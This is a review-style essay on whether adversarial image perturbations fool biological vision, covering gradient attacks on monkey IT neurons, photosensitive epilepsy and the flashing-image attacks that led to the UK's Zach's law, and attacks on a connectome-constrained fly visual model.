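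Elsayed and colleagues warned in 2018 that anyone trying to fool people who have unlimited time to look would need a better source of truth than human labels. One option is to ask about something that can be measured. An attacker could alter the texture and shading around two printed lines, leave the lines untouched, and ask viewers which is longer. Visual illusions already cause errors of this kind, but their designers did not find them by computing small changes to ordinary photographs. If small changes computed by attacking a model of human vision altered viewers' answers, experimenters could measure the lines with a ruler to check whether those answers were wrong.

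## Recordings from the visual neurons of monkeys

When a person names an altered picture, the experimenter learns one choice per viewing. Electrodes in a monkey's visual cortex record spike counts from many sites at once, and each count can change by small amounts. This gives an attacker enough information to fit a network to the monkey's own neurons within days and compute gradients on that network. This is not white-box access, but it is much closer than anyone has come with a person.

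### Six days of attacks on one monkey

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, attacked 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex. IT is the last stage of the primate pathway for recognising objects, roughly comparable to a network's final feature layer. A site is the patch of tissue around one electrode, which usually picks up several neighbouring neurons. The experiment ran as a loop:

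1. Guo and colleagues took a ResNet-50 that had been through adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 2, and gave it 21 outputs, one for each site. At first, the weights leading to these outputs were random.
2. For each photograph and site, they used projected gradient descent to compute one change that should raise the site's response and one that should lower it. They kept whichever had the larger predicted effect.
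3. They showed the monkey the original and altered photographs in shuffled order, for 100 milliseconds each, in a session of about five hours. They counted each site's spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after a picture appeared.
4. They retrained the whole network on these counts, and used it to alter a new set of photographs for the next day.

An original and its altered copy appeared 25 minutes apart on average, so a site's response to one is unlikely to have affected its response to the other.

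The attack improved as the network learned. At a budget of 1, the altered pictures changed the sites' responses 2.7 times as much on the sixth day, after 100,000 samples, as on the second day, after 20,000. Guo and colleagues also showed 50 people pairs of pictures, each for a tenth of a second, and asked whether the two were identical. At the same budget, people were right 51% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

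### How the sites compare with units in a network

Spikes per second and the activity of a network unit have no common scale, so Guo and colleagues divided each by its own normal variation. For one site or unit, the normalised sensitivity at a budget ε is

( average over images x of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |r(x + δ) − r(x)| ] ) / σ

Here r is the response, δ is the change to the image, and σ is the standard deviation of the response across many unaltered images. If σ is 40 spikes per second at a site, and the worst change within the budget shifts the response by 60 spikes per second on average, the site's sensitivity is 60/40, or 1.5.

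In a standard ResNet-50, small changes to an image moved the units of the final feature layer by more than 10σ on average. The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive, consistent with the view that brains are robust. But the units of two networks adversarially trained at a budget of 3 were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites.

The figure for IT is a lower bound. Guo and colleagues attacked the network units using the units' true gradients and kept the best of 100 attempts, whereas they attacked the IT sites through an imperfect model. They also measured the sites' sensitivity conservatively. Averaging absolute differences would have counted the neurons' random variation as sensitivity, so they added a change in a site's response if it went in the direction the previous day's model had predicted and subtracted it otherwise. A better attack could only raise the figure for IT, so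 it could not reverse the comparison with the robust networks.

The comparison is still inexact, because a recording site pools the activity of several neurons, while a model unit is a single number. If neighbouring neurons responded to an image change in opposite ways, their responses would partly cancel, and the site would look more stable than its individual neurons are.

Small changes to a picture could also reverse a site's apparent preferences. Guo and colleagues found each site's most and least preferred categories among the thousand in ImageNet, then altered pictures from the least preferred one. At an average budget of 4, a site responded to these as strongly as it normally did to its most preferred category. At a budget of 10, the average response was 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the most preferred categories. Yet the altered pictures usually did not look like members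 of the most preferred category, so a change in content is unlikely to explain the sites' responses. This also suggests that a site's firing does not signal that a picture belongs to its most preferred category, so increasing it is not the same as making the monkey misclassify the picture.

### Pushing several sites in a chosen direction

Guo and colleagues aimed each image change at one site and did not try to keep activity at the others constant. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to control about ten sites together, in three monkeys. On the first day they recorded responses to more than 10,000 photographs, and overnight they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to those responses. They then altered new photographs to produce a chosen pattern of changes across the sites, such as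 raising activity equally at sites 2 and 5 while leaving the rest unchanged. They showed the monkeys the altered photographs the next day.

Gaziv and colleagues rescaled the responses so that ordinary photographs produced the same standard deviation, σ, in every direction. They then measured the push along the chosen direction and the side effects in all other directions. The typical push was 2.7σ, about 2.6 times the side effects. The side effects differed from picture to picture, so averaging over several pictures cancelled some of them and raised the ratio to 4.9. When the researchers targeted single sites, they raised the responses at three of them by 5.4σ, 3.8σ and 3.5σ, while responses at the other sites in the group mostly stayed close to normal.

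Outside a laboratory, the eyes jump to a new part of the scene several times a second. To imitate this, the researchers cut eight pieces from each of twelve smartphone photographs and showed them in sequence, for about 180 milliseconds each. They altered every piece toward the same goal, and this pushed the neurons' responses by 2.9σ, compared with 3.2σ for isolated pictures. But the monkeys kept their gaze still, and the researchers knew in advance which piece would come next. Their model predicted that one fixed change added to every picture would have almost no net effect, so an attacker would have to compute a new change for each glance.

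These results can't be compared with Guo and colleagues' budgets, because Gaziv and colleagues limited the side effects on the neurons rather than the size of the change to the picture. They judged the changes nearly imperceptible by eye, without a formal test. The recordings also covered about ten sites in IT, a region of some ten million neurons, so the changes may have had large side effects elsewhere in the region.

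### Why the choice of network matters

Both experiments relied on robust networks. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a robust ResNet-50 with a standard one. The researchers fitted both networks to IT sites in two monkeys, and the networks predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each network to make graded versions of ten photographs, intended to raise or lower a site's response in even steps. The correlation between intended and actual responses averaged 0.86 for the robust network and 0.47 for the standard one in the first monkey, and 0.71 and 0.31 in the second. The robust network tended to alter the contours of faces, and the standard one altered textures such as hair and fur.

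Prince and colleagues followed this with a larger evaluation in 2026. Reznik and colleagues cite it as showing that adversarially trained networks control neurons better than non-robust networks do. According to *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026), the evaluation also found that a network that predicts neurons well may still fail to control them. An attacker who chose a network by its predictions alone could therefore end up with a weak attack and conclude that the neurons were robust.

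The opposite mistake is also possible. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* fitted fourteen pre-trained networks to scans of four people's brains, in regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. The networks predicted the scans with similar accuracy. But at an ℓ2 budget of 5, calculated changes to an image could push a standard network's predicted brain response far outside the normal range, while the predictions of robust networks moved much less. Changes computed on one standard network also had little effect on the others.

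Nobody scanned people while they looked at these altered pictures, so the swings show only how the fitted networks behave. If all these networks predicted the brain's responses correctly, a change that shifted one network's prediction should have shifted the others' predictions too. A network can be fragile because of its original training and remain fragile after it is fitted to brain data, so only recordings can show whether the brain is fragile in the same way.

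### The same altered faces shown to monkeys and people

None of these experiments tested whether the pictures that changed the neurons' responses also changed what anyone saw. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues had tested this earlier, with much larger changes to the pictures (*Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, 2020). They altered pictures of human faces to look like monkey faces, then showed them to two monkeys with electrodes in face-selective parts of IT and to people online. They limited the changes to the equivalent of ℓ2 distances of about 21 to 43 in a colour image, whereas the closest of 250 monkey faces was typically about 80 away from a human face.

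Yuan and colleagues computed some of the changes on a standard network that they had fitted to 22 face neurons. They also trained a simple classifier to tell human from monkey faces by the responses of the monkeys' neurons, and it was about 98% accurate on unaltered faces. When their best neuron-based method made the largest changes allowed, the classifier labeled 19% of the altered faces as monkey faces. People, who saw each picture for at least a second, called 64% of them monkey faces. Changes computed on 14 standard networks, without any neural data, had almost no effect on the neurons or on people.

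So in this experiment human perception was less stable than the readout from the neurons. The comparison is rough, because the neurons belonged to another species, the electrodes sampled very few of them, and the monkeys saw each picture for only 100 milliseconds. When Yuan and colleagues altered monkey faces to look human, however, blurring or noise alone made the classifier mistake many monkey faces for human ones, while people were much less affected.

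The pictures that changed the neurons' activity most tended to be those that changed people's answers. The match was about as close as differences between individuals allowed. This is good evidence that IT activity and perception change together when the change to the picture is large. We can learn little from it about human errors, though, because half the answers switched to "monkey" at an ℓ2 distance of about 42, which is enough to draw a monkey's features onto a face. The networks switched at about 2.2.

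### Fragile neurons and stable perception

Guo and colleagues find their results puzzling because perception seems robust, yet the neurons behind it are more sensitive than expected. They suggest that perception may not be robust after all, or that some unknown mechanism corrects the errors, either across the population of IT neurons or in a later area.

The robust networks in their comparison had units almost as sensitive as the IT sites, yet these networks are much harder to fool than a standard ResNet-50. Sensitive units can therefore belong to a system whose answers are fairly stable. That still doesn't explain why people seem harder to fool than robust networks. In experiments by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, fooling people took about twice the perturbation budget needed to fool robust networks.

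Averaging could explain some of the stability. Suppose a later area decides whether a picture shows a dog by adding up the responses of 10,000 sites, which vary independently from picture to picture, each with a standard deviation of σ. The total has a standard deviation of 100σ. If an attacker shifts the response of only one site, by 4σ, the total moves by only 0.04 of its standard deviation, so the monkey should still see a dog.

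But averaging does not protect against an attacker who targets the total. Moving every site by 0.04σ in the attacker's chosen direction would shift the total by 400σ, or four of the total's standard deviations. Standard networks also add up many units, yet they remain vulnerable to adversarial examples.

Gaziv and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker could move ten sites together with a small change to a picture, but whether such a change could move thousands is unknown. If σ is the standard deviation of all the pictures along some direction, the averages of two equally common categories can be at most 2σ apart along it. A push of 2.7σ along the direction that a monkey used to tell the categories apart would therefore nearly always carry a typical picture of one category past the midpoint between the averages. But the monkey presumably uses far more than ten sites, and the push available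 along its actual direction could be much smaller.

A later area might also be insensitive to the directions in which small image changes disturb IT. For example, if it adds two sites with equal weight, raising one by 3σ and lowering the other by 3σ leaves the sum unchanged. Gaziv and colleagues favour an idea of this kind, in which many states of IT correspond to one percept. The detection test at a budget of 1 is consistent with this idea, since people could not see changes that altered the responses of the monkey's neurons, but the test compares human perception with monkey neurons.

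The brain cannot ignore every direction of change in IT activity. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) reports that electrical stimulation chosen using a model can change what primates do in visual tasks, and the faces used by Yuan and colleagues changed neural responses and answers together. Selective readout would make perception robust only if small image changes could not also push IT activity in the directions that the readout uses. Nobody has tried to push it in those directions with small image changes.

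Guo and colleagues and Gaziv and colleagues stopped counting spikes 170 milliseconds after a picture appeared, so we can't tell from their data whether feedback later restores the normal pattern. Yuan and colleagues followed the responses over time and found no consistent sign that attacks computed on standard networks worked better early in the response than late. But those attacks barely worked at any time, so later processing had little to correct.

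Human perception may still be fragile, and attacks on people may have been too weak to show it. A budget of about 4 was enough to make IT sites respond to their least preferred category as if it were their favourite. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo needed a budget of 30 to get their target answer from people most of the time, but their networks had not been fitted to the people they tested. If such fitting made attacks on people 2.7 times as effective, as it did for the monkey's neurons between the second day and the sixth, and if effects grow in proportion to the budget, a budget of about 11 would achieve the same result. The size of that gain is only a guess, and 11 is still well above the budgets that defeat standard networks.

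### An attack on a monkey's choices

Guo and colleagues propose repeating their loop with behaviour instead of neurons. Experimenters would attack a model of the subject's choices, show the subject the altered pictures, refit the model and attack again. To separate all four explanations, they would have to record from IT at the same time. They could train a monkey to report which of two animals a picture shows, then find the combination of IT sites that best predicts its choices. They could then compute changes aimed at three kinds of target: single sites, the combination that predicts choices, and equally large combinations that do not. All the changes would have the same budget, and the recordings would continue until the monkey answered.

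| Explanation | Expected result at a small budget |
|---|---|
| Averaging over many sites | Single sites move easily, but no large combination does, and choices stay the same |
| Readout that ignores the disturbed directions | Combinations that do not predict choices move easily; the one that does hardly moves, and choices stay the same |
| Later processing | The combination that predicts choices moves at first, then recovers or loses its influence, and choices stay the same |
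| Fragile perception | The combination that predicts choices moves and stays moved, and choices change, with smaller budgets sufficing as the model improves |

Fitting the monkey's choices would take many more trials than fitting its neurons. Electrical stimulation could provide a check that doesn't depend on the picture. If using electrodes to shift IT activity along the chosen combination changed the monkey's answers, a later area would have to be using that combination.

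A changed choice would also have to be an error. The experimenters could check this by asking people who had not seen the originals to name the altered pictures without time pressure. This check would miss a flaw that people and monkeys share, but a budget of 3 or 4 is hardly enough to draw another animal.

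## Seizures set off by flashing and patterned images

Researchers who show altered pictures to monkeys or people usually want to change the viewer's answer. Flashing lights and some striped patterns can set off seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, which can leave them unable to answer at all. *Visually sensitive seizures* (Fisher, Acharya and colleagues, 2022), a review for the Epilepsy Foundation in the United States, traces the first description of seizures from bright lights to 1881. A 1953 report describes a boy who had seizures when he gazed at striped curtains or at his father's tie.

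### Who is at risk

Doctors test for photosensitivity by flashing a light while they record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In a photosensitive person, the flashes produce abnormal spikes, known as a photoparoxysmal response, often without outward signs of a seizure. Many more people have this response than have seizures.

| Group | What researchers counted | How common |
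|---|---|---|
| General population | Photosensitive epilepsy | about 1 in 4,000 |
| General population | Abnormal response to flashes | 0.3% to 8% |
| 743 healthy children aged 1 to 15 | Abnormal response to flashes | 8.3% |
| People with epilepsy | Abnormal response to flashes | 0.6% to 30% |

These figures come from Fisher and colleagues, who warn that few studies sampled the population evenly. *Photic- and pattern-induced seizures* (2005), an earlier review for the same foundation, gives a lower figure for seizures, about 1 in 10,000 people overall. It gives 1 in 4,000 only for one age group. Photosensitivity is most common in adolescents and about twice as common in females as in males. It is strongly inherited, so if one identical twin has the abnormal response, the other nearly always does. About half of the people with photosensitivity do not know they have it.

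If 1 person in 4,000 had some other unusual visual weakness, a study of 400 people, about the size of Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments, would have only a one-in-ten chance of including anyone with it.

### What happens in visual cortex

Fisher and colleagues call the mechanisms "largely unknown" but describe several clues. The visual cortex of photosensitive people is unusually excitable and produces larger electrical responses to visual stimuli than other people's does. But a large response is not enough to provoke a seizure. Some moving stripes cause discomfort and a large increase in blood flow in visual cortex without provoking one, presumably because the neurons do not fire synchronously. On this account, abnormal activity starts when synchronised firing covers more than a critical area of visual cortex, and the size of that area differs from person to person. The activity can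 then spread to the parietal and frontal lobes.

In *Gamma oscillations and photosensitive epilepsy*, Hermes, Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité and Winawer (2017) used published studies to examine why some still images provoke seizures while others pose little risk. When they compared pairs of image types, the type that produced larger gamma oscillations in healthy visual cortex was also more likely to provoke seizures, or the brain activity that precedes them, in patients. Gamma oscillations are rhythmic activity at roughly 30 to 80 cycles per second. They also found that other measures, such as the fMRI signal, predicted the risk much less well. That fits the idea that synchrony matters, since fMRI measures how active a region is but not whether its neurons fire in step. According to Medical Xpress' *Why some images trigger seizures* (2017), the team suggests that designers could make a striped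 image safer by lowering its contrast or making the pattern more like plaid.

The correlation doesn't show that gamma oscillations cause seizures. As *Do cortical gamma oscillations promote or suppress perception* points out, a dangerous image might trigger oscillations that help to prevent a seizure. Healthy brains also seem to limit their response to strong stimuli. The gamma response to large, high-contrast stripes weakens as the stripes move faster, and *Visual gamma oscillations predict sensory sensitivity in females* suggests that this damping, which was absent in one patient with epilepsy, protects the brain.

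If Hermes and colleagues are right, the images that endanger patients act on a circuit that everyone has. Photosensitive epilepsy could then be an extreme form of a normal response. But patients' brains differ in other ways too, including in the connections between regions, and researchers have linked several genes to the condition.

### The Pokémon broadcast of December 1997

On 16 December 1997, many children in Japan fell ill while watching an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon*, apparently because of a four-second scene of flashing coloured light. Snopes' *Pokeman Seizures* gives a figure of 618 children who reportedly had seizures and went to hospital, while Gizmodo's *Why do some still images trigger seizures* puts the number taken to hospital at almost 700. HealthDay's *Epilepsy Predisposed Kids to Pokémon Seizures* reports seizures in more than 100 children and adults.

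The broadcast also caused symptoms other than seizures, so the hospital totals are not counts of confirmed seizures. Furusho, Suzuki and colleagues (2002) compared seizures with the other symptoms by surveying children who came to 14 clinics for unrelated reasons in the two months after the broadcast (*A comparison survey of seizures and other symptoms of Pokemon phenomenon*). Snopes cites researchers who found that only a small fraction of the 618 children were diagnosed with photosensitive epilepsy.

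Most of the children who had seizures had not known that flashing colours could provoke them, according to Fisher and colleagues. A follow-up study described by HealthDay found that many of the people who had further seizures already had a diagnosis of epilepsy. Others developed epilepsy later, and probably would have done so without seeing the programme. These findings are compatible because epilepsy involves recurrent seizures, so a child with no earlier history could have one seizure in front of the television and never meet the definition of epilepsy.

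The broadcast showed the same few seconds of video to a national audience. At a rate of 1 in 4,000, every million viewers would include about 250 susceptible people. A laboratory study of a few hundred people would probably have missed the weakness, which most of those children had never noticed before that evening.

### Deliberate attacks and the law

Some people have used such images to attack people with epilepsy. In 2016, someone sent a flashing image with a menacing message over Twitter to a *Newsweek* journalist known to have epilepsy, who then had a seizure. In 2019, attackers posted seizure-inducing images to the Epilepsy Foundation's Twitter feed.

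A similar attack in the UK led to a change in the law. According to the Epilepsy Society (2022), an eight-year-old boy named Zach, who has epilepsy and cerebral palsy, was walking laps of his garden in May 2020 to raise money for the charity. Attackers flooded the charity's profile with flashing images. Zach was unharmed, but other people with epilepsy reported seizures after engaging with the fundraiser online, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Epilepsy Society reported that its chief executive, Clare Pelham, said the attackers were beyond the reach of a law written "in the time of typewriters and printer's ink".

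Section 183 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, often called Zach's law, came into force in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 31 January 2024. It makes it an offence to send flashing images electronically, without a reasonable excuse, in either of two situations:

- It is reasonably foreseeable that someone with epilepsy will be among the viewers, and the sender intends such a person to suffer harm.
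- The sender believes that a particular person, whom the sender knows or suspects to have epilepsy, will or might see the images, and intends that person to suffer harm.

A separate offence covers showing someone the images on a device. Harm means a seizure, alarm or distress. The prosecution has to prove intent, but not that anyone was harmed. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The section defines flashing images as images that risk causing a seizure in a viewer with photosensitive epilepsy, so an image that is harmless to nearly everyone can still meet the definition.

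### Limits that protect viewers

The UK, Japan, Russia and Italy regulate television pictures that could trigger seizures. For web pages, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, publishes a limit adapted from British and other broadcast rules. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.3.1 Three Flashes or Below Threshold (Level A)* explains that a page passes if nothing on it flashes more than three times in any second. Faster flashing can pass if the changes in brightness are small, or if the flashing area fills no more than a quarter of any patch of the visual field 10 degrees across, about the width of a fist at arm's length. Saturated red has a separate test.

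Software can check video against these limits, in some cases in close to real time. Trained inspectors can also identify patterns that can provoke seizures, according to *Visually-provoked seizures* (Fisher, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), the Epilepsy Foundation's latest expert consensus. The consensus also includes advice for architects, because striped surfaces in public spaces can provoke seizures.

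How well the limits work is less certain. The 2022 review gives an estimate that they protect at least two-thirds of the people at risk, and cites a Japanese study suggesting that broadcast guidelines reduced the number of people who had a first seizure while watching television. Neither result is a measured failure rate for screening. In an older guide, *Understanding WCAG 2.0*, W3C acknowledged that even a stricter rule could not prevent every seizure, because some people are so sensitive.

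The rules also have gaps. W3C cannot know how close a viewer sits or whether she enlarges the picture, and its flash rule does not cover still patterns, which the British and Japanese broadcast rules restrict along with flashes. *Photic- and pattern-induced seizures*, the 2005 expert consensus, notes that a prerecorded programme is easier to check than interactive media because inspectors can go through it frame by frame. Screening is voluntary in most countries. Disney-Pixar re-edited *Incredibles 2* only after audience members reported seizures.

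### Disrupting a brain and deceiving it

These images seem to fit Elsayed and colleagues' definition of an adversarial example as an input that causes a mistake, since a viewer who loses awareness during a task has certainly failed at it. Some failures are slighter, and one study in Fisher and colleagues' review found that people were slower at a motor task during the abnormal response to flashes. In an ordinary experiment, this slowing might look like a lapse of attention.

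The images resemble attacks in other ways. They enter through the eyes like any other picture, and one sequence can affect thousands of people whose brains the attacker has never measured. If Hermes and colleagues are right about gamma oscillations, the images act on a normal part of human vision, though only a minority of people have seizures as a result.

But the usual definition of an adversarial example requires a small, calculated change to something the viewer previously judged correctly. A flashing screen need not be an altered version of any ordinary picture, and the flashing is conspicuous. The size of the change, as measured by a norm, is also a poor guide to the danger. W3C exempts fine, balanced patterns, so an alternating checkerboard with small enough squares passes even if every pixel flips between black and white, the largest possible change under either the ℓ2 or the ℓ∞ norm.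 Standard networks, by contrast, are vulnerable to faint changes spread finely across the pixels.

Triggering a seizure depends much less on the exact details of the stimulus than attacking a network does. Elsayed and colleagues' changes almost stopped fooling networks when turned upside down, but a flashing screen would still be dangerous upside down. The danger depends on a few broad properties, such as how often a large area changes brightness, and the effect on a susceptible person can be dramatic. Doctors could therefore discover the danger without gradients, and simple software can screen for it. A weakness that depended on thousands of pixel values, each with a tiny effect, would be far harder to find, so the discovery of photosensitive epilepsy is little evidence that researchers would already have noticed such a weakness in people.

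Disrupting a brain also differs from deceiving it. A viewer who mistakes an altered picture of a spider for a snake can still see and answer questions, and she may have no reason to suspect an error. A seizure interferes with her ability to see or respond to any picture. Even answering "don't know" is a judgment about the altered picture, and a person who has lost awareness cannot make one.

Fisher and colleagues report that visual stimuli can make some people see lines or colours that aren't there, and some photosensitive seizures begin with colourful visual disturbances. These are false percepts, but they are not known to make a person mistake one object for another, and nobody has shown that an attacker could choose what the person sees.

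Photosensitive epilepsy refutes the claim that no image can make a human brain fail. It does not contradict the robust-brain view, which concerns only small changes to ordinary photographs. It gives the hidden-fragility view a precedent, since a person can have a serious visual weakness for years without knowing. But this weakness is rare and its effects are often obvious once triggered, so it does not show that most people have hidden errors of the kind that view predicts.

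Without provoking any seizures, researchers could test whether people prone to them are also easier to fool with altered images. Under medical supervision, they could show slightly altered still photographs, screened for safety, to people with and without the abnormal response to flashes. If the photosensitive group misnamed more of the altered photographs, but no more of the originals or of copies with random noise, an excitable visual cortex might make people easier to fool as well as more prone to seizures.

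## Gradient attacks on models wired like a fly's visual system

Researchers have mapped the connections in much of the fruit fly's visual system by tracing neurons and counting synapses under an electron microscope. A simulated network can copy this wiring diagram, called a connectome, and an attacker can compute gradients through the simulation as through any other network. Because the simulation copies the wiring, it is the closest thing yet to white-box access to a biological circuit. Guo and colleagues attacked a monkey's neurons through a network that predicted the neurons' responses but did not copy their wiring.

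### What researchers measured and what they fitted

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built the model. It covers the early stages of fly vision, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1,513,231 connections. The neurons are arranged in 721 columns, and each column processes light from one small patch of the scene. The strength of a connection is

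w = α · σ · N

N is the number of synapses between the two neurons, counted from the microscope images. σ is +1 if the connection excites the receiving neuron and −1 if it inhibits it. The researchers inferred this sign mostly from gene activity in each type of neuron. α is the strength of a single synapse. Nobody has measured it for every connection, so it is a free parameter, shared by all connections from one type of neuron to another. The model has 604 of these strengths, plus a resting voltage and a response time for each type of neuron, for a total of 734 free parameters. A network of about the same size built without a wiring diagram would have over two billion.

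Lappalainen and colleagues set the free parameters by training the model to estimate motion in clips from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film. A small artificial network, the decoder, converted the neurons' activity into an estimate of motion at each point. The decoder received activity from only one moment at a time, so the fly model itself had to detect the motion.

The training used no recordings from flies, yet the model predicted many of them. Experiments had shown whether each of 32 cell types responds more to brightening or to darkening, and the median prediction of 50 trained copies of the model was right for all 32. The copies also predicted that T4 cells prefer moving bright edges and T5 cells prefer moving dark edges. These two types are the first cells in the fly's visual pathway to respond selectively to the direction of motion.

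Individual copies are less reliable. All 50 have the same wiring, but training gave them different synapse strengths. In some copies, a type of T4 cell that prefers upward motion in real flies prefers downward motion or no direction at all. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) checked all eight types of T4 and T5 cell in every copy. In 190 of the 400 cases, the preferred direction was within 45° of the real fly's, compared with the 100 expected by chance. So the exact gradients an attacker can compute for a copy may be wrong for a fly.

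### Surface textures that hide a collision

*Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model could tell if an approaching object would hit the observer. The researchers combined two trained copies of the model, because no single copy had the right preferences for all eight types of T4 and T5 cell. Real flies detect approaching objects with later neurons that the model leaves out. In place of those neurons, the researchers trained another decoder to predict a hit or a miss from T4 and T5 activity.

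In each trial, a sphere or cube flew towards the observer in a simulated three-dimensional scene. The attacker could repaint the object's surface but not change its path, and the paint stayed fixed to the object as it grew in view. Repainting an object doesn't change whether it will hit the observer, so "miss" is an error by the scene standard. However, a texture could blend the object into the background. A model that then failed to detect the object would lack the information it needed, and any other viewer might fail to detect it too.

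The table gives each network's accuracy, averaged over a range of perturbation sizes. The noise and the attacks covered different ranges, so figures can be compared only within a column. RAFT is a standard artificial network for estimating motion.

| Network | Random noise on the texture | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly model | 98.9% | 37.9% | 56.9% |
| Fly-like network with learned connections | 99.1% | 53.7% | 65.8% |
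| The same, pruned to the fly model's number of connections | 98.5% | 61.6% | 67.5% |
| Small convolutional network (two frames) | 93.1% | 38.5% | 59.2% |
| RAFT | 98.6% | 76.6% | 79.3% |

The fly model also withstood flicker, camera shake, fog and noise across the whole image. Its neurons respond gradually, which averages out disturbances that change from frame to frame. An optimised texture persists for the whole approach, so this averaging doesn't remove it.

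Garcia-Duran and colleagues set large perturbation budgets on a logit scale, which stretches out the values near black and near white. The largest ℓ∞ budget was enough to turn a nearly black point nearly white. They also ran an attack designed to find small changes. The smallest changes that fooled the fly model on at least 80% of frames had an average ℓ2 size of 16.1. Spread evenly over a texture of 128 by 128 values running from 0 to 1, that is about 32 grey levels per value. These textures are therefore visible patterns, unlike the faint changes that fool standard image classifiers.

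### How the textures resemble an illusion

When a pattern moves in steps and swaps light for dark at each step, it appears to move backwards. This is called the reverse-phi illusion. According to *Method and software for using m-sequences to characterize parallel components*, nearly every animal that perceives stepwise motion, including humans, is susceptible to it.

Leonhardt, Meier and colleagues (2017), in *Neural mechanisms underlying sensitivity to reverse-phi motion in the fly*, tested reverse-phi motion on flies that walked in place on a floating ball, surrounded by screens. Flies normally turn with a moving scene, which is thought to help them hold a straight course. These flies did so with ordinary striped patterns but turned the opposite way with slow reverse-phi patterns. At high speeds, depending on stripe width, they turned with the true motion again. Silencing the T4 and T5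 cells showed that both responses to reverse-phi depend on them.

A model of motion detection that Hassenstein and Reichardt proposed in 1956, from work on a weevil, explains the illusion. It compares the brightness at one point with the brightness at a neighbouring point a moment later. Garcia-Duran and colleagues adapted it to approaching objects, whose images expand:

g = average of [ C_in(t − τ) · C_out(t) − C_out(t − τ) · C_in(t) ]

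C is the brightness at a point minus the average brightness of the view. "In" and "out" are neighbouring points nearer to and further from the centre, and the delay τ is 80 milliseconds. Suppose a bright patch, with C = 1, moves from the inner point to the outer one. The first product is 1 and the second is 0, so g is positive, which signals expansion. If the patch turns dark on the way, with C = −1, the first product is −1, so g is negative, which signals contraction. An unchanging texture can also produce a contraction signal if, as the object grows, a dark patch reaches the outer point 80 milliseconds after a bright patch was at the inner one.

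The optimised textures did reverse g, to values close to those from reverse-phi. Garcia-Duran and colleagues then optimised textures to lower g without the fly model, using only a seventy-year-old formula. When shown these textures, the model's estimated probability of a hit fell to about 0.3. Textures that raised g kept it above 0.8. An attacker can therefore make the model miss a collision without access to its connections.

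The reversal is also evidence against camouflage as the whole explanation. Blending the object into the background would push g towards zero, but it would not make the object appear to recede. The researchers also searched near each attacked texture and found one that restored the right answer, though it was just as unlike the training textures, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the errors.

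The evidence from the simulated neurons is weaker. On a scale where the response to the original texture is 0 and the response to reverse-phi is 1, the attacked texture moved T4 and T5 activity to 0.20, and the restored texture, which the model classified correctly, moved it to 0.15. The attacked textures and the illusion clearly have an input property in common, but their effects on the neurons are only partly similar.

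The illusion also isn't specific to fly wiring. *Exploring and explaining properties of motion processing in biological brains* describes responses to reverse-phi in visual cortex cells and in an artificial network trained to estimate motion. In Dhawan's tests, at one combination of stripe width and speed, reverse-phi fooled 37 of the 50 copies of the fly model and all ten of the small and medium-sized convolutional networks.

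### Does the wiring make the model more robust?

Garcia-Duran and colleagues found that the fly model was easier to attack than similar networks without the fly's wiring, the opposite of what we would expect if evolution had shaped that wiring to resist calculated changes. Their main control had the same types of neuron and the same gradual responses, but it learned its own connection strengths instead of using the measured synapse counts and signs. It was more robust than the fly model in almost every test. After they pruned it to the fly model's number of connections, it was more robust than the fly model under every adversarial attack, but less robust to flicker.

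This doesn't show that the wiring causes fragility, because the pruned control had about 1.5 million trained parameters, compared with the fly model's 734, and the researchers tested only one trained network of each kind. The fly model was efficient, though, using less than a hundred-thousandth of RAFT's computation.

Dhawan's attack gave a result more favourable to the fly model. He showed moving stripes to the ten copies with the best recorded scores and looked for the smallest ℓ∞ change that would turn the estimated direction by more than 90°, measured as a fraction of the contrast (the difference in brightness between light and dark stripes). At contrasts from 0.05 to 0.5, the attack needed a change of 0.21 to 0.27 of the contrast to do this to the fly model. For a convolutional network with the same number of parameters, counting the fly model's decoder, it needed about half as much,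 0.13 and 0.14 of the contrast, at the two contrasts with the most data.

But the advantage nearly disappeared against bigger convolutional networks, which took 0.15 to 0.25. These networks also differed from the fly model in their dynamics and training length, so neither study isolates the effect of the wiring.

At a contrast of 0.5, the change needed to fool the fly model was about 35 grey levels, on stripes that differed by about 128. Random noise as large as the smallest successful attack never reversed the direction in 660 trials across all the networks, so the gradient calculation mattered. But its advantage was small, since adding stripes that moved the other way also worked at about twice the size.

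Those added stripes had to be about as strong as the original ones, and with stripes that strong, "backwards" is arguably a correct description of the film. The optimised change was only about half as strong as the original stripes, so the true motion was still the stronger signal and "backwards" is easier to call an error. But Dhawan suggests that the optimised change also works by adding opposite motion where the model is most sensitive. If so, part of that change is real backwards motion.

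### What a test on living flies could show

Neither study showed its altered stimuli to living flies, and the attacks may not carry over to them. The model leaves out electrical synapses and the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond. It also fails to reproduce another illusion, in which flies turn when they see a stationary pattern that repeatedly brightens gradually and darkens abruptly. Only 3 of the model's 50 copies matched the flies' direction for each of the pattern's two orientations, and no copy matched it for both.

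The attacks don't transfer reliably between copies. Changes just large enough to fool one copy fooled another only 15% of the time, although the two had identical wiring. Allowing changes about 40% larger than the typical minimum raised this to 61%. An attacker who wanted to fool a real fly would therefore do better to compute one change that worked on many copies, and to allow that change to be larger.

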